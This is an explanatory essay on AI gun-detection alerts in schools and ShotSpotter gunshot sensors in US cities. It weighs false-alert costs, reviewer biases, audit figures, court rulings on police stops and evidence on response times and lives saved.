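Alaimo compared sending police with not sending them. Another option is to check first. The table adds it, using invented losses measured in units of one false armed response. Ignoring a real gun is a loss of 100, as above. Checking when there is no gun is a loss of 0.05, for the staff time and some worry. Checking when there is a gun delays police, which forfeits a tenth of the good they would have done, a loss of 10.

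| Alert | Probability of a real gun | Cost of ignoring | Cost of checking first | Cost of sending armed police at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 0.09% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer passes 5% of false alerts | 1.6% | 1.59 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Reviewer passes 1% of false alerts | 7.5% | 7.49 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

With only two options, police should go in the second and third cases, which matches Alaimo's view. If checking first is added as a third option, it is best in every row. Sending armed police at once is best only when the probability is above about 8.7 percent.

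In the last row, the check is only slightly better than sending police at once, and it would be worse if the delay lost a fifth of the benefit instead of a tenth. In the middle row, it would be worse only if the delay lost more than half of the benefit. So the case for another check grows as the review gets weaker, and the company's argument is strongest when its reviewers are good.

Officers can also set off while someone checks the alert. This loses no time, but the dispatcher has to tell them that the alert is unconfirmed, and they have to hold back from the person until they hear more. Something close to this happened in Oviedo, though by accident. The students still went through a lockdown, which is a large part of the harm a false response does in a school.

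Vendors and officials have more to fear from a missed gun than from a false alert. Parents will ask why the system missed a gun, but after a false alert the school can thank everyone for a quick response, as the principal at Lawton Chiles did. Marlow expects individual reviewers to have a similar bias. He told the Post that a reviewer who hears that the computer has detected a gun and that seconds may matter will err towards calling the object a weapon.

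### Do reviewers trust the machine too much?

This worry is usually called automation bias. In a classic 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that announced events they needed to respond to, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

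Recent results are milder. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US military cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds per aircraft to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer.

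In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent. These percentages are of all trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for cadets.

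Training may explain part of the cadets' advantage, as the researchers suggest, but the groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Skill at the task does not seem to explain the whole gap, though, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

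Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The number of trials in the calculation is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests these people were not excluded. The figure therefore may not show that distrust was a bigger problem than trust.

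The aircraft spotters formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's result, whereas a reviewer of gun alerts sees a picture only because software has already flagged it. This could increase automation bias, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with aids that are consistently accurate. Gun-detection software does not seem accurate to its reviewers. A person who cancels 99 alerts in 100 has little reason to believe the hundredth just because a computer produced it.

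The image in Oviedo was itself persuasive, so blind trust in the software is a poor explanation for the reviewers' mistake. Alaimo said the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", and reviewers with a military or police background would have a firm idea of what that looks like.

In a Dutch experiment, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Just like I thought*, 2023) gave 124 street-level police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a suspect was on the run, and the officer had to choose which of two places to close off. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would normally pick. For the cash-machine robbery it was the one near the motorway, since those robbers usually leave in fast cars. A mock AI system recommended the usual place to some officers and the other place to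 the rest, with or without a sentence of explanation.

Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional judgement. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for advice that matched and between 4.7 and 5.0 for advice that did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Explanations of the advice made no statistically significant difference.

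Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they already think, but the effect they found was weaker than that. Even advice that went against officers' instincts scored above the middle of the scale, and about half a point or less below advice that matched them. The difference still matters for alerts. An experienced officer is a useful check on an implausible alert, but a weaker one when the machine's mistake resembles something the officer has trained for, such as a figure in a tactical vest with a long object at the shoulder.

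Software that explains its alerts may not correct a reviewer's instincts. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in a predictive policing system with retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures raised the retired officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

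### What too many false alerts do to people

Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer paying attention. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz popularised the term "cry-wolf effect" in a 1984 book, which drew on experiments where he threatened people with electric shocks and then called the shocks off. People reacted less to the next threat.

In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured the effect on behaviour by giving participants a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, so when a quarter were true, they answered about a quarter. This is a poor strategy for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because they are as likely to ignore a true alarm as a false one. If only 7.5 percent of alerts were correct, an official who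 responded this way would ignore more than nine in ten real guns.

Experiments have also compared aids that often raise false alarms with aids that often miss real problems. In a 2007 study by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, 32 students steered a cursor while an aid monitored a set of gauges for them. Misses made the students check the gauges more often themselves. False alarms hurt overall performance more. They made students slower to respond to the aid's alarms and also less willing to rely on it when it was silent.

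That result weakens the case for alerting on a fraction of a doubt. The extra alerts are meant to improve safety, but they make every alert less useful, including the real ones. In the cost rule, F should include the slower response to the next alert.

The effect is not universal. A 2009 study by Wickens and several colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but mostly ones they were right to ignore, and the study found no sign that safety suffered. Controllers can see the aircraft on screen and have often noticed the conflict before the alert sounds, whereas a principal with a text message has much less information.

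The experience of Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania is closer to Breznitz's. In November 2026 the school switched off a weapon detector made by CurvePoint. The detector uses no cameras. Small sensors near the doors pick up changes in Wi-Fi signals as people walk past, which is supposed to reveal a gun in a bag or under a coat. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) describes its installation at five doorways in December 2025. The company's laboratory tests had shown 95 percent accuracy and a 4 percent false-positive rate. A district official said the detector "really doesn't put any more work on our staff".

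The laboratory numbers already made that unlikely. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, a nearby district in the same pilot, said 1,000 students came through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. A false-positive rate of 4 percent would produce 40 false alerts before the first lesson, or almost two a minute. If one student brought a gun on one day of a 180-day school year, the detector would raise about 7,200 false alerts over the year and have a 95 percent chance of detecting the gun.

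The detector did worse in the school building. TechSpot reports that binders, metal water bottles and battery packs set it off. The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which might have made the detector its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and described the school as a test site rather than an operational deployment.

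In the company's favour, pilots are meant to find this out, the district gets its money back, and there are no reports of police stopping a student because of it. But the accuracy target was a bad one, because with one gun in 180,000 entries, a detector that never raised an alert would be more than 99.99 percent accurate. Schools should ask vendors how many alerts to expect in a week and how many of those will be for real guns.

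Smith's argument for looking for hidden weapons is also worth considering. He told Reese that if the attacker already has a gun in hand, the school's police officer has to draw one too, whereas an early warning of a concealed gun lets the officer step in more calmly. But early warnings can only help in this way if officers believe them, and officers would not believe two alerts a minute.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

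Reviewers who see almost no real guns face another difficulty, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Psychologists have studied this mostly with airport baggage in mind. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists many later studies that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

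Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that radiologists and American airport screeners are susceptible to it too, and calls it stubborn. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in one set of experiments, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also raised the number of false alarms.

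Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything demand more evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage studies, describes how people say "nothing there" sooner when targets are rare, and both their correct detections and their false alarms fall. Two newer experiments fit this explanation less well. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people turned virtual cubes to look for a letter T on one of the sides. They missed more when only 10 percent of the trials had a T than when half did, but they did not give up sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at the same two rates and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right,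 shorter shifts might help more than stricter instructions.

In the invented city, fewer than one alert in 1,000 shows a real gun, so guns are ten times rarer than targets were in Wolfe's hardest condition. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of the guns instead of 10 percent, the software and reviewer together would miss 37 percent of the guns that pass the cameras.

I would not apply the laboratory figure directly to gun alerts, and buyers shouldn't either. Baggage screeners search a crowded picture, while the gun reviewer gets an image with the suspicious object already marked, which should make it harder to overlook. The pressure Marlow describes also pushes reviewers to pass alerts, while the rarity of real guns pushes them to cancel. In Oviedo, that pressure could have led the reviewer to pass the alert. Cases where a reviewer wrongly cancelled one are much harder to find, because a cancelled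 alert about a real gun leads to no lockdown or news report unless someone fires.

Managers could measure both errors by mixing known pictures of guns and of harmless lookalikes into the reviewers' normal queue. Airports do something similar when they project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The evidence that this keeps people alert is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen. The test pictures would still show how often reviewers are wrong, and so which row of the table applies to a school. ZeroEyes instead reports that it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That is about one a day across customers in 48 states, but precision can't be calculated without the number of false alerts.

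### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old killed a classmate and wounded others in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville before killing himself. The district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's software, but it never raised an alert on the gun, so no reviewer saw it.

The district and the company gave different reasons. The district's spokesperson, Sean Braisted, said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible and this was not a malfunction, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. After Antonyous Henin, a student who survived being shot, sued Omnilert, the company told WPLN News that school officials had put the software on about a quarter of the cameras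 (*He survived the Antioch High shooting*). It said that only one of those was in the cafeteria, and that it pointed at a different part of the room.

If that is right, the software's sensitivity hardly mattered. There was only a one in four chance that the software was monitoring any randomly chosen camera, and this gun stayed hidden until the shooting started. Reviewers can only check alerts that the software sends. Nothing in these reports suggests that staff relaxed because the software sent no alerts, as the students in Skitka's simulator did, so Antioch is evidence about coverage and concealment more than about automation bias.

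The cafeteria camera did raise an alert a little later, when police officers came in with their guns drawn. Omnilert cites this as proof that the system worked. The system did detect guns, but the reviewer had to tell a police officer from an attacker, and a vendor's count of weapons detected can include the weapons of both.

Marc Zimmerman, who codirects a firearm injury institute at the University of Michigan, told Musa that there is no data showing that gun-detection software prevents school shootings. He could still see why a district would buy it: "I mean, why not?" Besides the purchase price, one reason is that every added camera produces false alerts that someone has to judge. Nashville has since put Omnilert on more cameras and installed Evolv's walk-through scanners in all its middle and high schools. If a school expanded the software from a quarter of its cameras to all of them,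 and the added cameras covered similar traffic, false alerts would roughly quadruple. Without more reviewers, the school would have about a quarter as much review time for each image.

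## Gunshot sensors in Chicago and New York

A gunshot sensor gives police a sound and a location. Officers who find nothing there usually cannot tell whether someone fired and left or a firecracker went off. Camera alerts are easier to check because they include an image. In Baltimore County and Oviedo, people who looked again could see that the images showed no gun.

The best-known system of this kind is ShotSpotter, which detects and locates outdoor gunfire. The company that sells it, renamed SoundThinking in 2023, says more than 180 American cities use it (The Conversation, 2026). New York police signed up in 2014. Chicago, once the company's largest customer, switched the system off in September 2024.

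### From a bang to a patrol car

The sensors are microphones with precise clocks, usually on roofs and light poles. Sound travels about 343 metres a second in mild weather, so a bang reaches the nearer sensors first. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances from the gun to two sensors, t₁ and t₂ the arrival times, and c the speed of sound. Then

d₁ − d₂ = c × (t₁ − t₂)

If one sensor picks up a gunshot 0.3 seconds before another, the gun is about 100 metres closer to the first. All the points that fit this difference form a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the gun should be where the two cross. Further sensors help rule out wrong crossings and average out errors. Buildings cause many of those errors, since a sound that takes a 20-metre detour arrives about 0.06 seconds late. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

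Police in Pittsburgh tested the location method by firing live rounds. In *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), ShotSpotter employees who owned shares in the company analysed the recordings. With six or more sensors, they could locate 96 percent of the shots to within 15 metres. Every sound in the test was a gunshot, so the test cannot measure how often the system mistakes other sounds for gunshots.

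Software makes the first attempt to distinguish gunfire from other loud sounds. The sound of fireworks and car backfires tends to travel less far than gunfire and reach fewer sensors, which helps. In St. Louis, the system dismissed 168,554 sounds and sent police 68,010 alerts between January 2021 and September 2025, according to *FY21 – SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation* (2026) by Mares, Murphy and Maier, two of whom work for the St. Louis police.

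An analyst at the company's review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up, and confirms or changes the software's label. This normally takes less than a minute. The analyst can also note how many rounds were fired and whether there seems to have been more than one shooter.

The way alerts reach officers varies by city. In Chicago, police analysts in district offices passed the alert to the city's emergency centre, which sent a car. Officers with the ShotSpotter app on their phones could also respond without waiting to be dispatched. The department gave alerts the same priority as gun crimes in progress and warned officers that a shooter might still be there. In Durham, North Carolina, alerts went straight to the computers in the nearest patrol cars.

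### What the auditors counted

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) compared the police log of alerts with what officers recorded at the scene. In June 2023 police received 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, or 13 percent, and classed 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. The other 771 remained unconfirmed. Across the eight months that the audit sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 percent.

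New York's contract measured something else. It required a score of at least 90 percent on this formula:

score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The numerator includes every alert, whether or not anyone fired a gun, so false alerts raise the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, for a score of 78 percent. Another 165 false alerts would have raised it to 90 percent. A fairer formula would count only confirmed alerts, because the missed shootings are all confirmed. If police had confirmed 15 percent of the 105 alerts, a rate within the range the auditors found citywide in other months, the score would be about 35 percent.

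The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) matched 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 with the outcomes that officers reported. In 4,556 cases, officers reported a crime that probably involved a gun, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome.

Durham ran a one-year ShotSpotter pilot from December 2022. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) compared the alerts with 911 calls. Police confirmed 9 percent of the incidents reported only by an alert. The evaluation's percentages imply that police confirmed about 28 percent of the incidents reported only by phone and 44 percent of those with both an alert and a call.

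The pattern was similar in Fayetteville, also in North Carolina, but the rates were higher. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, counted an alert as confirmed if police had recorded any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report. By that definition, police confirmed 67.2 percent of the alerts that came with a 911 call and 23.7 percent of the rest. A much stricter test was whether the incident appeared in the city's public data on crimes against persons. Only 1.5 percent of the incidents with an alert and no call did, compared with 5.8 percent of those with only a call.

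The St. Louis evaluation has the most favourable headline figure. Mares and colleagues conclude that police found evidence of gunfire for about 28 percent of ShotSpotter incidents, counting follow-up investigations. But they seem to have added two percentages of different totals. Police found evidence in 6.08 percent of 50,371 incidents on the first visit, and in 22.20 percent of 16,729 follow-up investigations. Those percentages add up to the reported 28.28 percent, although police followed up only about a quarter of all alerts. Adding the cases instead gives 6,775, or about 13 percent of the incidents. The 28 percent figure does hold in Dutchtown, a neighbourhood that got sensors in March 2025, because police there followed up nearly every alert.

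In Detroit, researchers obtained police records on 5,853 alerts from the first deployment, which began in 2021. Officers recovered at least one gun after 798 alerts but made an arrest after only two, the researchers told The Conversation. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since stops after alerts in Chicago led to arrests more often than to recovered guns. Detroit's arrest records are probably incomplete, or the gun column includes other evidence. The city's police chief has given two figures for arrests in 2025, 78 and 256.

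| City | Period | Alerts | Share with evidence | What counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | June 2023 | 940 | 13% | Physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting |
| Chicago | Jan 2020 – May 2021 | 50,176 | 9% | A report of a crime that probably involved a gun |
| Durham | Dec 2022 – Dec 2023 | about 1,040 | 16% | Confirmation by police |
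| Fayetteville | Sept 2023 – March 2025 | 975 | 33% | Any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report |
| St. Louis | Jan 2021 – Sept 2025 | 50,371 incidents | 13% | A crime number after the first visit or a follow-up |
| Detroit | From 2021 | 5,853 | 14% | A recovered gun |

The differences between cities probably owe as much to the last column, and to how hard officers looked, as to the sensors.

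### Why an unconfirmed alert is not a false one

Officers often find no evidence of real gunfire. Revolvers keep their spent casings, people pick up casings that do fall, and the rest are easy to miss in the grass at night. Neighbours may also not want to talk.

In St. Louis, officers often missed evidence on their first visit. In Dutchtown, they found evidence for 57 of 605 incidents (9 percent) on the first visit, and follow-up investigations found evidence for another 114. An audit that counted only first visits would have classed those 114 as unconfirmed. Follow-ups can also lead police to confirm an alert wrongly, because a casing found on a street with frequent gunfire may come from an earlier shooting.

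Precision in New York in June 2023 was therefore somewhere between 13 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire.

Calls to 911 can narrow the range a little. In Durham, residents also called about 57 percent of the alerts that police confirmed, but only about 21 percent of all alerts. If residents called equally often about all real gunfire and never about anything else, about 37 percent of the alerts were real. That is probably an underestimate, because people are more likely to call about a burst of shots or a wounded person, and those incidents also leave more evidence. But people also call about fireworks, which raises the estimate.

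Missed shootings are easier to count, because a person with a gunshot wound is hard to overlook. In Durham, someone was shot in 52 incidents in the pilot area. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, and residents called 911 about 50. The system is not designed to detect shots indoors, but eight of the misses were due to malfunction or human error. In St. Louis, Mares and colleagues found alerts for 94 of 144 outdoor homicides. Of the 144, 19 matched a sound that the system had picked up and dismissed, though some matches may be coincidences.

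### How the company, police and critics read the figures

SoundThinking has advertised 97 percent accuracy, a figure checked by a consultancy it hired. The calculation relies on police departments to report errors, so an unconfirmed alert counts as correct unless a department says otherwise. Officers who find an empty street have no proof of an error and little reason to report one.

Critics often treat alerts as false when police find no gun crime. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a count by the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, that 89 percent of alerts in Chicago led police to no gun crime. It presents these as "false positive" reports. The count is sound, but it measures what police found, not whether a gun was fired.

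New York police object to using confirmed shootings as a measure. They told the auditors that evidence can turn up after the first visit, which is the only one their log records. The department doesn't track later confirmations, so it cannot say how many there are. The St. Louis results suggest there could be many.

The company also relies on a 2016 Brookings Institution study by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac, who estimated that only about 12 percent of gunfire leads to a 911 call. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* (2026) cites the study as evidence that most gunfire goes unreported. But Carr and Doleac measured gunfire with ShotSpotter data. If many of the alerts were false, people would rightly not have called about them, and the true reporting rate would be higher. The study therefore cannot show that the alerts are accurate.

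A city could measure precision properly by picking a few hundred alerts at random, searching each location thoroughly in daylight and collecting all nearby video, regardless of what the first officers found. It should do the same at random spots without an alert, to learn how often old casings turn up anyway.

### What happens at the scene

In Chicago, the inspector general's staff found stop reports for 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, or 2.1 percent. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those 1,056 alerts, up to seven after a single alert. They recovered at least one gun after 152 of them, or about one in seven. Vice's *Police Are Using Gunshot Detection Tech to Justify Stop and Frisks* gives the total as 152 guns, but the figure counts alerts, and one alert can lead to several guns.

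The true number of stops is probably higher. A search for the words "spotter" and "SST" in officers' written accounts found another 1,366 stop reports that did not match any alert. The inspector general's staff read a sample of 72 and found that in many of them, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as part of their reason for the stop. According to PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, the office also found that officers gave alerts as part of their reason for a pat-down after a stop had begun.

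An alert history is weak evidence about a person and not very good evidence about a place. It includes all the unconfirmed alerts, and it exists only where there are sensors, which covered 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts. A street elsewhere in the city with the same amount of gunfire would have no history. If the stops then count as signs of crime in the area, they can help justify more stops there, a feedback loop that also affects predictive policing.

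A correct alert can also end badly. At about 2:36 a.m. on 29 March 2021, ShotSpotter correctly detected gunfire in Chicago's Little Village neighbourhood. Prosecutors said that a 21-year-old man had fired at a passing car. Officers arrived within minutes and found him with 13-year-old Adam Toledo. An officer chased Toledo down an alley and shot him dead. Video shows that Toledo dropped a gun behind a fence and was raising his hands when the officer fired less than a second later. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officer. Better software would not have changed this response, though different rules on chasing people on foot might have.

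In January 2024, Chicago officers answering another alert came across a boy outside a house. They heard a bang, and an officer fired shots at him that missed. The city's police oversight agency found that he had been lighting fireworks and had no gun. It's unclear whether his fireworks also set off the alert, but the officers had come to look for a shooter, which probably affected how they interpreted the bang. The officers in Paul Taylor's simulator, who had heard a false report of a gun, made a similar mistake when they saw a phone.

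### Who decides that a sound was a gunshot

The analyst's label matters more when the alert is used as evidence in court. Chicago police arrested Michael Williams, a man in his sixties, in August 2020 for the murder of Safarain Herring, a passenger in his car. Williams said someone in another car fired the shot. Prosecutors had no eyewitness, motive or weapon. They relied on silent video of the car and a ShotSpotter alert that placed a gunshot nearby.

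According to Williams's lawyers, the software first labelled the sound a firework, and an analyst changed it to a gunshot within about a minute. Months later, they said, a second company employee changed the location in the records to one that matched the prosecution's account. The company denied altering evidence and said the coordinates in its original alert and its later court report were consistent. When the defence asked for a hearing on whether the technology was reliable enough to use at trial, prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence. They dropped the case for lack of evidence in July 2021, after Williams had spent about eleven months in jail.

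The two changes raise different problems. In the first, an analyst overruled the software. Cities pay for this review, and it is needed because the software often confuses fireworks and gunshots. The analyst also knew nothing about Williams. But a jury should be able to hear that the software and the analyst disagreed about the sound. The second change came after police had a suspect, when people at the company could learn which location would help the case.

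A case in Rochester, New York, is a clearer example of the risk. In 2016 a police officer shot Silvon Simmons, and police said that Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter first labelled the sound as a helicopter. An analyst changed the label to gunfire, and the company later found additional shots in the recording after police asked it to look again. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun, and the judge then threw out the conviction. The company could avoid this problem by giving requests for a second review to an analyst who does not know what the police expect to hear.

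### Does an alert justify a stop?

To stop someone, police need reasonable suspicion about that particular person. An alert is evidence that someone fired a gun at a certain place and time, but it doesn't describe anyone, so officers still have to connect it to the person they stop.

A rough calculation shows how much this second step matters. Suppose that half of all alerts are real gunfire and that the shooter is still nearby in half of those cases. With four people on the street, the chance that a given person is the shooter is 0.5 × 0.5 / 4, or about 6 percent. With only one person, it is 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and courts don't set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but the calculation helps explain why courts care so much about how quickly officers arrived and how many people they saw.

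In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld a stop in Peoria, Illinois. ShotSpotter and 911 callers had reported shots before five in the morning. About five minutes later, an officer stopped the only car he saw leaving the street. He found a gun in the car and a passenger, Terrill Rickmon, with a gunshot wound. Two of the three judges based their decision on everything the officer knew, including the calls, the hour, the short delay and the lack of other traffic. They compared the alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that an alert alone would be enough. The dissenting judge, Diane Wood, thought even the combination was too weak, because only the car's location connected it to the shots.

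Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a stop that had less support in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Milwaukee officers reached the site of an alert within about a minute and saw one person, Avan Nimmer. He noticed them, walked faster, turned his left side away and reached towards it. The officers stopped him and found a gun. There was no 911 call, and the court relied on the alert, his behaviour and his being alone so close to the scene so soon afterwards.

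Federal judges in Washington, DC, have ruled both ways on police stops that followed gunshot alerts. In *United States v. Carter* (2020), a trial judge threw out evidence from a stop because the officers had too little to connect the man to the gunfire. In *United States v. Jones* (2021), the appeals court there upheld the stop of a man who was alone on the block shortly after an alert.

None of these rulings allows police to stop someone just for being near an alert. The courts do accept that the alert probably came from gunfire, usually without much evidence of how often alerts do. In *Rickmon*, 911 calls supplied some of that evidence. In *Nimmer*, the alert was the only report of gunfire, and alerts without a 911 call had the lowest confirmation rates in Durham and Fayetteville.

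A history of alerts is even weaker grounds for a stop. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough for a stop, but can count alongside behaviour such as running away at the sight of police. Officers can use a history of alerts to argue that an area is high-crime. They would still need a reason to suspect the person, and a careful judge might ask how many of the alerts police had confirmed.

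Durham's police set their own limit in a written procedure, which said that officers "shall not detain or arrest based solely on a ShotSpotter notification". Cook and Soliman report that the pilot drew no complaints from residents and think the rule may be part of the reason.

### Faster to gunshots, slower to other calls

The best argument for the sensors is that a wounded person may get help sooner. In most cities, police respond faster to alerts than to 911 calls about gunfire. The New York auditors found that police took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach the scene after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a call about shots outdoors. The five-minute gap suggested by earlier published figures came from comparing alerts with emergency calls of all kinds, including burglaries. Police replied that the real gap is larger than the auditors' figure, because people take time to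 call.

In Fayetteville, the median response time was about seven minutes for alerts and nine for calls. In Durham, response times fell by 1.2 minutes more in the pilot area than in the rest of the city. The company says Pittsburgh's city controller also found a reduction, and cites a council member who put it at five minutes. Researchers in Detroit found no difference.

Faster arrival did not clearly improve investigations. In Durham, alerts without a 911 call led police to seven incidents in which they made an arrest and 71 in which they collected evidence, all of which they would otherwise have missed. When residents had also called 911, the alert made no measurable difference to arrests or evidence.

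Officers who go to an alert are not available for other calls. Chicago police were sending cars to about 70 alerts a day when Topper and Ferrazares (2023) studied the effect on the most urgent 911 calls. The system reached different police districts at different times between 2016 and 2022, so they could compare districts that had just received it with districts that did not have it yet. They estimate that it delayed the dispatch of officers to urgent calls by about a minute and their arrival by nearly two, and made arrests on these calls about 9 percent less likely. The delays were worse when fewer officers were on duty, which is consistent with alerts taking up officers' time.

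In May 2026, the University of Chicago Justice Project reported that in areas of Chicago that had gunshot sensors, police reached urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster in the six months after the city shut the sensors down than in the six months before. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited the result as proof that the city was right to shut them down, according to City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026).

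Ralph Clark, the company's chief executive, made two good objections. Response times in areas without sensors improved by about two minutes too, so only 2.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown. The project also compared spring and summer with autumn and winter, when police are less busy. The improvement relative to other areas was small until December, three months after the shutdown. Clark says a comparison with the previous winter would show almost no effect, but he gives no numbers. He also complains that gunshot calls were left out, which is less convincing because the project's claim was about other 911 calls. The remaining 2.2 minutes happen to be close to Topper and Ferrazares's estimate, which is better evidence.

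Mares and colleagues reject the idea that alerts slow other police work in St. Louis, but they measured only responses to gunfire, so they could not test this. They did find some strain in those responses. After Dutchtown got its sensors, officers took almost nine minutes longer to respond to gunfire reports there than a comparison with a neighbouring area would predict, though the estimate is uncertain. Alerts cluster late at night, when the department has few officers on duty.

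The size of the problem depends on the number of alerts. Durham's alerts added only 2.3 deployments a day, raising the city's total at that priority level by about 2 percent. New York officers spent at least 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm, counting one officer per alert.

### Does it reduce shootings or save lives?

Residents may expect ShotSpotter to reduce gun crime, the researcher Daniel Lawrence told Michigan Advance in *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Its maker, SoundThinking, no longer claims that it does. The company's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* describes ShotSpotter as an alert and dispatch system, not "a gun violence reduction tool".

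Most of the research supports that more modest description. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found that the sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. In Philadelphia, researchers placed a small number of sensors partly at random. Reports of gunfire rose by 259 percent, but confirmed shootings did not rise significantly. A study of Kansas City and Chicago found that police collected more ballistic evidence in the part of Kansas City with sensors, but solved no more shootings in either city.

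A few results are more encouraging. Davis and colleagues estimate that violent crime in Detroit fell by 6.5 percent where police had the system, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5 percent. In Dutchtown, gun assaults fell by about 40 percent relative to a neighbouring area. That estimate is based on six months of data and 28 assaults, and the reduction was not statistically significant for outdoor assaults, the ones the sensors are designed to detect.

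The most important claim is that the sensors help victims survive. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, a separate group from the Justice Project, compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without the system. Victims were about four percentage points less likely to die where there were sensors, and the overall death rate was 17 percent. If the same difference held for all 2,124 shootings in those districts in 2023, the sensors would save about 85 lives a year. The researchers put the chance that the effect is real at roughly three in four, which Clark leaves out when he first cites the number.

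The possible benefit deserves serious attention despite a one in four chance that there is none, because saving 85 lives a year would outweigh many wasted trips. Individual cases also provide supporting evidence. In July 2023, Durham officers reached a man with life-threatening wounds less than four minutes after an alert and stopped the bleeding. The first 911 call came 47 seconds after the alert, so the system may have saved his life, though Cook and Soliman call this uncertain.

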